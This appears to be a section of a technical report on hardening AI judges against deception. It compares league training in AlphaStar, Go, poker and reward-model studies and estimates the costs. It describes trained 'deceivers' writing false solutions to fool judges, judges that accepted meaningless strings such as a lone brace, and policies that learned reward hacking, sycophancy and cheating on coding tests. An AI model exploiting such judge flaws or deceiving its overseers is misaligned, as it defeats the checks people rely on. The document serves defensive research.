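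| Main agents' opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All saved players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Saved players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only against its current self became almost as strong as one trained with the mixture, but it forgot much more. A developer who measured only strength would have seen little reason to keep past versions as opponents.

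They then added the exploiters. Relative population performance measures how robust a whole league is. It is the league's expected result against a rival population when each plays its best mixture of saved players, and 50% means the two are evenly matched.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
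| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Each type of exploiter improved both measures, robustness far more than strength. But the robustness figure describes the whole league, including the exploiters, whose unusual strategies make the mixture harder to beat. A developer who deploys a single judge would not get that benefit. The Elo gain is better evidence of how much exploiters help a single agent. However, the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so main agents that had trained with league exploiters may have done better partly because they had met similar opponents.

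In the full run, main agents kept improving against 17 agents that followed particular human strategies and took no part in league training. The main exploiters' results got worse over time, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents became harder to find. However, each exploiter had a limited number of steps before its reset, so a longer search might have found more weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues note that the games against people don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games, since opponents didn't know they were playing it.

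### A league for a judge

In a league for training a judge, the judge plays the role of the main agent and a deceiver plays the role of the main exploiter. One round would go as follows.

1. The main judge trains on the whole pool, which contains honest solutions and the saved lies of every earlier deceiver. Deceivers whose lies still get past it have more weight.
2. The developer freezes the judge and trains a fresh deceiver against it. Training stops when the judge accepts most of the deceiver's lies or when the deceiver reaches a fixed number of steps.
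3. The developer checks the accepted solutions against the ground truth and keeps the false ones as successful lies.
4. Most of these lies go into the pool, along with correct solutions by the same deceiver, so that its style does not reveal the label. The developer holds back the rest for testing.
5. The deceiver resets to its original weights. The judge resumes training, and the developer then tests it on the held-back lies, on older lies and on honest solutions.

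Kirchner and colleagues' experiment already contains much of this, but their deceiver shared its weights with the honest answerer, so it could not specialise in deception. The separate deceivers they trained to attack saved judges were closer to exploiters, but they used those only for measurement.

The counterpart of a league exploiter would be a deceiver rewarded only for lies that get past every saved judge. It could expose weaknesses that survive retraining, such as errors that all the judges inherit from the same base model. This deceiver may be optional when resources are short. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, kept a main exploiter that reset every generation but dropped league exploiters to save computing power.

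A developer could also tell each deceiver what kind of error to make. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with assigned goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which chose their own strategies. The developer could take the goals from a grid of error types and places to hide them, like the grid DACE uses for attacks.

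### Where a judge differs from a StarCraft player

StarCraft's rules determine who has won, but in a judge's league someone has to establish that an accepted solution is false. Labelling mistakes matter more as the judge improves. Suppose a deceiver writes 10,000 solutions, 500 of which are correct, and the labels wrongly mark 2% of the correct ones as false. If the judge accepts every correct solution and 20% of the false ones, the developer collects 1,900 false solutions and 10 mislabelled correct ones. If the judge improves until it accepts only 0.1% of the false solutions, the developer collects about 10 false solutions and still 10 mislabelled correct ones. About half of the new training examples would then teach the judge to reject correct solutions.

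Automatic checkers do sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared their checker for mathematics answers with a hand check of 200 responses. The two disagreed on five, all of them correct answers in a format the checker didn't expect. When successful lies become rare, a developer should therefore check them more carefully before adding them to the pool.

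A judge also has to accept honest answers, whereas a StarCraft agent only has to win. A judge could defeat every exploiter by rejecting everything, so developers have to measure how many correct solutions it rejects in each round. Prioritised sampling increases the risk of wrongly rejecting honest answers because the lies that get the most weight are often those that look most like honest work. Keeping a fixed share of honest solutions in the training data, including difficult or oddly written ones, would help to stop the judge from rejecting honest work along with the lies.

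A StarCraft agent can practise against itself and copy an exploiter's strategy, but a judge and a deceiver have different roles. Judge training therefore has no counterpart to the self-play that makes up 35% of an AlphaStar main agent's games, and saved judges are useful only as targets for deceivers. AlphaStar's exploiters also reset to a network that had learned from 971,000 human games and could play many strategies, whereas a language model without comparable practice in deception may return to the same few lies after every reset.

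### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use an exploiter to protect a reward model. Their Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its flaws. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the Hacker's reward is

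$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. A further penalty keeps the Hacker close to its starting model. In a second stage, the Auditor's weights stay fixed while a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of $A$, so suspected exploits earn little.

The method trains one Hacker throughout the first stage and stores up to 1,000 of its past answers in a buffer, but it does not save past versions of the Hacker. An answer enters the buffer only if it appears to be an exploit and the Auditor still classifies it as genuine. When the buffer is full, new answers replace those that the Auditor now detects easily. Beigi and colleagues call this a form of fictitious play, but fictitious play never drops an old strategy. The buffer holds a mixture of difficult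 examples from earlier in training, which cannot adapt to the current Auditor as a saved Hacker could.

A larger buffer of stored answers helped up to a point. The two main measures were how often the final policy cheated on coding tests and how often it was sycophantic, meaning it abandoned a correct answer because the user disagreed. Increasing the buffer from 250 to 1,000 answers lowered cheating from 25.0% to 18.4% and sycophancy from 40.7% to 36.4%. Doubling it to 2,000 lowered each by at most another 0.3 points. Beigi and colleagues do not report a run without a buffer.

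They also tested a simpler method, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Policy | Sycophancy | Cheating on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Trained with the original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Trained with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
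| Trained with the original reward model and the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The third row most closely resembles adding an exploiter's lies to a judge's training data. It accounts for about four fifths of the improvement for sycophancy and two thirds for cheating. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the exploits, even without a separate Auditor.

The experiment also supports giving an exploiter its own reward. When the Hacker trained on the same combined score as the final policy, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Beigi and colleagues explain that this score also rewards good answers, so the Hacker shifts towards writing them. A deceiver that gets no reward for correct solutions should avoid this problem.

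Auditors only partly recognised types of exploit they had not been trained on. Those trained on sycophancy could detect answers padded to look better, and those trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors also misclassified 4% to 9% of answers in each direction. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward in the second stage and exploits kept 5% to 7%, so the method tolerated these errors better than a judge that simply accepts or rejects answers would.

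Beigi and colleagues did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. The second-stage policy did train against it, but they describe that pressure as milder than the Hacker's. Their results therefore show that the Auditor helps with ordinary training, but not how well it would withstand another exploiter.

### Flawed opponents in poker

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a similarly varied pool, but to exploit weak players rather than to resist exploitation. Its opponents come from a league of its highest-rated past versions, a wider collection of past checkpoints, and hand-built players with obvious flaws, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. Unlike AlphaHoldem, the system it builds on, the agent can also use a record of all its earlier hands against the same opponent.

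In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against the flawed players from its training, and 1.16 against twelve flawed players it had not faced. An agent trained in the style of AlphaHoldem, with only the league and no record of past hands, won about 0.5 against the first group. These are averages over eight training runs.

Much of the trained agent's advantage depended on seeing the record. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record, the agent's winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, about the level of the simpler agent. Varied opponents seem to have helped mainly by teaching the agent to recognise a player's style and adjust to it. In a judge, that skill could do harm by encouraging the authorship shortcut.

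No version leaves out only the past checkpoints or only the flawed players, so the comparisons do not show what each pool contributed. The unfamiliar opponents also combined or varied styles from training. The agent nearly broke even against a player using a Nash equilibrium strategy, but such a player does not search for weaknesses, so this result does not measure the agent's exploitability.

### Repeated attack and defence in Go

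Go provides the clearest test of a program that has learned to beat its past adversaries. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person, but an adversary that loses to human amateurs beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo became immune to this adversary after some training on such positions. The adversary then trained further against the improved program and won 47% of games with a slight variation of the same trick.

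Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this cycle of attack and defence nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then a new adversary trained against the updated program. KataGo's training data still included games from all earlier rounds. With moderate search, the final program beat every earlier adversary in nearly all games.

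The defended program still lost to new adversaries. How often it lost depended on the number of visits, which measures how much the program searches before each move. The ninth adversary, a continuation of the eighth, won 42% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. Another adversary started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker and had no access to the intermediate versions of the program. It used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits, far more visits than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

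The defence made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the second of these adversaries won 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. But both new adversaries still used rings of stones. They varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a person who has learned the trick. The program had evidently learned to handle particular versions of the trick rather than the trick in general, as a judge does when it learns one tell after another.

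Using a different kind of network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. The program lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

These experiments do not test a full league. Each round had one adversary, which continued training from the previous one, so it was likely to produce another version of the same attack. Starting from an earlier checkpoint sometimes produced a new attack. One such adversary, trained against a version of KataGo that had practised on ring positions, won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This supports AlphaStar's use of resets. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible solution but did not try them.

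A Go program should be easier to defend than a judge, because each turn allows a limited number of moves and the program can become more resistant to attack without playing worse in ordinary games. A judge has to deal with any text and may reject honest answers as it becomes more robust. But the Go adversaries could consult the program's own network while choosing moves, and a deceiver that sees only the judge's verdicts would have less information.

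### How much an unbeaten record is worth

If a judge catches the lies of every exploiter in its training pool, that shows only that it learned from them. The defended Go program also beat every exploiter it had trained against. A better test is to train new exploiters against the finished judge and keep their lies out of its training data. Even then, if ten independent exploiters all fail, the probability that another from the same procedure would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

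That calculation covers only exploiters with the same starting model, problems and number of training steps. Lyu and colleagues show how much the starting model matters. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge's approval as the only reward. Some of their judges accepted meaningless answers, including one that accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

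A model can learn to exploit such a flaw only if it sometimes produces one of these meaningless answers by chance and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their experiment), $\hat p$ is the share of the model's answers that fit a pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern.

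Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fitted any of 14 known patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main experiment took hold at an exposure below 1.92. In three runs against the most vulnerable judge, an unprepared model found no exploit in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues then added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. The prepared models exploited their judges in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. The judges' flaws had not changed, so an exploiter can fail because of its own habits or because the problems are easy, even when the judge is flawed.

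An exploiter may also miss the judge's worst flaw. In all 12 of those runs, the first pattern the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted at the highest rate. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and in three they correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first. An exploiter may therefore just move to another weakness once the first one it finds is repaired.

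A more demanding test would use exploiters with different starting models and prepare some with known tricks, much as Murgoci and colleagues built flawed players by hand. It would include hard problems and allow enough training for lies that are rare at first to become common. The developer could then report which exploiters failed and how long each had searched. In Go, the two new adversaries used just under 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program, so a search that stopped at 1% would probably have missed both.

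## What does the added variety cost?

Adding adversaries to a judge's training creates several separate costs, which grow at different rates:

- training the extra deceivers;
- labelling their answers as true or false;
- training the judge on more examples;
- storing old deceivers and running them again;
- testing every judge against every deceiver;
- losing accuracy against the current deceiver, if older lies take up part of a fixed-size training set.

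### A worked budget

Wolf and colleagues' experiment with reward models had four rounds, each with 1,000 labelled comparisons. A judge that trains only on the newest comparisons processes 4,000 in total for each pass through its data. Under concatenation, where the judge trains on all the comparisons so far, it processes 1,000 in the first round, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, which makes 10,000. Both rules need the same 4,000 labels.

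With $k$ rounds of $n$ comparisons, newest-only training processes $kn$ examples per pass and concatenation processes

$$n(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{n\,k(k+1)}{2}.$$

If the judge restarts every round and goes through all its data again, concatenation therefore processes $(k+1)/2$ times as many. That is 2.5 times for four rounds and 5.5 times for ten.

Training on a fixed-size sample processes no more examples than newest-only training, and it can need fewer labels. In round $i$, a sample of $n$ comparisons includes $n/i$ from each round so far. Each round therefore contributes the most comparisons when it is new, and later samples can reuse their labels. With $n = 1{,}000$, a developer who chose this rule in advance could label 1,000 comparisons in the first round, then 500, 333 and 250, for a total of 2,083. Wolf and colleagues labelled all 4,000, but their fixed-size samples did at least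 as well as newest-only training. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who pays people for labels could avoid paying for almost half of them.

Suppose the developer also trains $m$ exploiters in each round, and each supplies as many labelled examples as the ordinary deceiver. The table uses $n = 1{,}000$ and assumes the developer saves one judge per round.

| Cost | Formula | 4 rounds, no exploiters | 4 rounds, 3 exploiters each | 10 rounds, 3 exploiters each |
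|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver training runs | $k(1+m)$ | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Labels for the judge's data | $nk(1+m)$ | 4,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Examples per pass, newest only | $nk(1+m)$ | 4,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Examples per pass, concatenation | $n(1+m)k(k+1)/2$ | 10,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Cells in the cross-play table | $k^2(1+m)$ | 16 | 64 | 400 |

Using three exploiters per round quadruples all compute requirements. Extra rounds add little compute at first, but the compute needed for concatenation and the cross-play table grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

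Training the deceivers will often take the most compute. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers, so four runs produce about 307,000. If the judge makes five passes through its data, concatenation adds only 30,000 training examples over four rounds. Later runs may also take longer, because a more robust judge is harder to fool. If each round's deceiver needed 50% more steps than the last, four rounds would take about as many steps as eight runs of the original length.

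The label counts in the table exclude any labels used to train the deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues' deceiver is rewarded only for incorrect solutions, so all those 76,800 answers must be labeled. This is practical if a program can check final answers, but impractical if people have to. A developer without such a program could assign the deceiver an answer already known to be wrong, as in a debate. Some games also produce their own labels. *DUEL* (2026), which trains a model on images and text by having it play against an adversary, reports no annotation cost and about 48 GPU-hours of training.

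### Testing every pair

Filling in a judge's cross-play table takes fairly few labels, because every judge can be tested on the same answers. With 500 test answers per deceiver, the 64-cell table takes 32,000 verdicts but only 8,000 labels.

Testing takes more work in games, since each pair of agents has to play. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a league of 583 StarCraft II agents at Tencent. They tested about half of them against one another, with 100 matches per pair. This took around 4 million matches, compared with 25.7 million for training. Testing all 583 would have taken about 17 million.

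A cap on the size of the pool limits the number of tests. In Murgoci and colleagues' poker league, a new agent plays every current member and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher. Each new agent therefore needs the same number of tests however long training lasts. When training a judge, this rule could discard a deceiver that rarely succeeds but uses a trick no other deceiver uses. Murgoci and colleagues also keep a separate buffer of past versions, which reduces that risk.

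### When old examples crowd out new ones

By the tenth round, only 100 comparisons in a fixed-size sample of 1,000 come from the newest round, so the judge gets less practice against the deceiver it currently faces. Wolf and colleagues saw no loss from this over four rounds, but a study of the card game Big 2 found a small one.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares agents trained against their current selves with agents trained against saved checkpoints. Training against checkpoints lowered the win rate against the strongest test opponent from 43.5% to 40.6% with one learning algorithm and from 32.5% to 28.8% with another. The study attributes this to a diluted learning signal and suggests that the extra diversity might improve robustness in longer training. It tested agents against three fixed opponents, so it would not have detected a gain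 in resistance to new exploiters.

Adding old examples without removing any new ones avoids the dilution but requires more training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) does this in its hardest task, writing abstracts for research grants. The judge learns to tell real abstracts from generated ones, and its score is the generator's only reward. Each judge update uses 2,048 current examples and 1,024 replayed ones, half of them real and half generated. Replay therefore makes each update 50% larger.

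The replayed text comes from the last 500 batches, so the judge eventually stops seeing the oldest text. The judge's accuracy on replayed text stayed high, while its accuracy on current text repeatedly fell and recovered. Bou and colleagues do not report a run without replay, so it is unknown how much the extra training helped the judge stay accurate on replayed text.

### Saved answers and live opponents

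Storing a deceiver's answers takes almost no space. A 500-word solution is about 3 kilobytes, while a deceiver with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes, enough for more than four million such solutions. A developer can keep a single base model and a much smaller file per deceiver by training only a small set of added weights for each one, as Kim and Lee did in one experiment.

Running an old deceiver takes more work than reusing its stored answers. It has to write every new answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each answer then needs a label. A model typically performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one. If the judge and deceiver are the same size and the judge trains on each new answer once, writing the answers adds about a third to the arithmetic. It often adds more than a third to the time, because hardware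 is less efficient at writing text than at reading it. A stored answer needs writing and labelling only once, however many later judges train on it.

Stored answers help to prevent forgetting, but they are poor at exposing new weaknesses because they cannot adapt to the new judge.

Running old deceivers throughout training may not be worth the compute if they no longer learn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, practising against saved attackers barely helped the defender. It would take less compute to train the judge on stored answers and run each old deceiver only once per round, as a test. Any new lies that got past the judge could then be added to the stored answers.

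### How much computing power AlphaStar used

Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar's full league of 12 agents for 44 days. Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, so the league used 384 TPUs for a total of about 16,900 TPU-days. Each agent also ran 16,000 games at once on about 150 processors with 28 cores each, so the whole league ran 192,000 games at a time on about 50,400 cores.

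Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so three quarters of this computing power went to agents that nobody intended to use after training. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) gives a 2019 cloud price of $8 an hour for a third-generation TPU. At that price, the TPUs would have cost about $3.2 million, including $2.4 million for the exploiters. The processors, the staff and any earlier experiments would have cost extra.

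Goodman and colleagues give different figures for the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster level. They say that training took 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, but those numbers come from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about an earlier version that played only one of the game's three races and beat two professionals in December 2018. Vinyals and colleagues confirm that those matches used a preliminary version. The Grandmaster version used more than six times as many TPU-days per agent (1,408 compared with 224).

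*Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) gives figures of 500,000 CPUs and 3,000 GPUs, which match neither version. The first figure is about ten times the number of processor cores in the original paper. The second is probably a count of TPU cores, since 384 TPUs with eight cores each have 3,072 cores. Han and colleagues also arrive at 3,072.

### Cheaper leagues

In 2020, Han and colleagues ran a league with less computing power than AlphaStar's, using 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores for 57 days. Their league generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and processed it at about 1/30. The final agent won 35 of 36 games against human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. But it learned only one race on one map, and its network had 20 million parameters compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, so the reduction in computing was not due to the league's design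 alone.

The first attempt, a small copy of AlphaStar's league, failed. Within days, the main agent settled on one of two simple early attacks, and the exploiters showed little variety. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days before each reset. With fewer steps, an exploiter reset to the imitation network could not catch up with the main agent.

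Han and colleagues changed the exploiters in two ways. They started some from networks fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, so these exploiters did not have to discover it. They also let exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that was still winning 20% to 50% of its games, instead of always resetting. In week-long tests on the same hardware, this league produced stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's league did.

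This complicates the case for resetting deceivers when training a judge. A deceiver that is reset every round may learn a new kind of lie, but only if the developer has enough computation to train it until it becomes convincing. With little computation, it may be better to continue training some old deceivers and start others from models that already use different tricks. *SCC*, another StarCraft agent from this period, also reached the level of top human players with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation.

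Bairamian and colleagues, several of them at the games company Ubisoft, made each exploiter learn faster. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether it has won. Theirs also uses its opponent's own estimate of how the game is going. On every move except the last, its reward is

$$R - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s', a),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q(s', a)$ is how well the opponent expects to do if it takes action $a$ in the new situation $s'$, $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The exploiter therefore earns more for moves that worsen the opponent's prospects.

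Bairamian and colleagues tested this in *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game, with two GPUs and one machine to run the games. In 100 hours, their league trained 16 exploiters that could each beat the current main agent in at least 85% of duels, while a league with ordinary exploiters trained 13. In a separate comparison after 24 hours of training, their main agent won 80% of duels against the ordinary league's main agent, and 70% and 66% against main agents from two leagues whose exploiters had hand-designed rewards. These figures compare the best of three runs for each league, and the researchers did not train new exploiters against the finished agents.

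Judge training already has a similar shortcut, because deceivers usually learn from the judge's score rather than just "accept" or "reject". A judge that could also score unfinished solutions might help deceivers learn even faster.

A more recent design uses no live exploiters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single racing agent against about 55 saved versions of itself and 20 fixed opponents. Four of the fixed opponents were trained only to drive fast laps alone, and the other 16 are snapshots of four agents trained together. For judges, the equivalent would be a standard set of deceivers that a developer trains once and reuses for every new judge. This would take little compute per judge, but none of the deceivers would have been trained to find that judge's weaknesses.

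### Why a generalist may need to be larger

Variety can also require a bigger judge. Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but they did not give the judge the program's results. They kept the generator the same and varied the judge's size. The table gives the generator's final score on new problems, with parameters in billions. The last column is for a generator that the checking program rewarded directly.

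| Task | Generator's size | Score with a judge of equal size | Score with a larger judge | Score with the checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6 | 86.1% | 94.9% (size 4) | 93.8% |
| Reaching a target number in code | 1.7 | 71.8% | 87.8% (size 32) | 85.8% |
| Deriving chemical formulas | 8 | 77.3% | 81.6% (size 32) | 67.9% |

In the coding task, where the score includes partial credit, the judge that beat the checking program was 19 times the generator's size. Smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse. In chemistry, even the judge that was the same size as the generator did better than the program. One possible reason is that a generator can't learn from the program when all its attempts at a problem are wrong, while a judge can still score some attempts above others.

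The multiplication task suggests why a judge that generalises needs more capacity. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a small judge can easily learn to check it. A specialist can rely on that check while its generator often gets the last digit wrong. Once the generator usually gets it right, the judge has to check the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carries. A generalist therefore has to do most of the multiplication, and it needs still more capacity if it must also remember the signs that gave away earlier generators. Pathak and Dufour's small image classifiers similarly learned only some of the features that gave fakes away.

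Bou and colleagues' judges had to answer in a single token, without reasoning. Letting them reason might have partly made up for their small size, but it would have used more compute. A larger judge does not always do better. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a judge with a hundredth of the answerer's pretraining compute became robust, while one the same size as the answerer did not improve from round to round.

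The extra size can add less computation than it seems, because these judges read only the final answer, whereas the generator writes out its reasoning first. If the generator writes 1,000 tokens and the judge reads 150, a judge almost seven times as large as the generator needs about the same amount of arithmetic per answer. A judge that had to read the whole solution would lose this advantage. Bou and colleagues also point out that a developer can discard the judge once the generator is trained, but that doesn't help one who wants to keep it for screening answers.

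### Comparing methods at equal cost

We should expect a method that uses more deceivers, labels and training to produce a better judge. To find out whether variety itself helps, a developer has to compare it with a less varied method that uses the same resources. Suppose the budget allows 16 deceiver training runs and 16,000 labels. One judge could face four rounds with an ordinary deceiver and three exploiters in each. Another could face four rounds with a single deceiver that trains four times as long and supplies four times as many answers. Both judges should get the same number of updates. The developer should then have new deceivers with equal training budgets attack each judge, and check how many honest answers each judge rejects.

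Two training methods can use the same number of labels but different amounts of computation. In the four-round budget, making five passes through the data means training on 20,000 examples for newest-only training and 50,000 for concatenation. Giving the newest-only judge 12.5 passes would match both the number of labels and the amount of training. Collecting 2,500 new comparisons per round would also match the amount of training, but would require 10,000 labels. The first approach matters more to a developer who pays people for labels, and the second to one who has an automatic checker.

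Only some studies come close to comparing methods that use equal training resources. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training agents for a fighting game, but it trained the PSRO agents for about 250 million steps and the league for about 700 million because the league had more agents. If the step limit in Vinyals and colleagues' smaller experiments applied to each agent, the leagues with exploiters used more computation in total than the league without them. The table lists what some of the main comparisons kept equal.

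| Study | Kept equal | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Labels per round | Judge updates under concatenation, and the number of runs |
| Park and Owens | Number of training images | Work of collecting more generators |
| Han and colleagues | Hardware and training time | Use of human games sorted by strategy |
| Bairamian and colleagues | Training time | Access to the opponent's own estimates |
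| Bou and colleagues | Generator and most training settings | Judge size, and longer training than with the checking program |

Wolf and colleagues come closest to a fair test of old data. They compare newest-only training with training on a fixed-size sample, using the same number of labels and judge updates for both. Han and colleagues and Bairamian and colleagues make the fairest comparisons of exploiters, but their agents play games. None of the five studies trained a judge to recognise false answers written to deceive it.
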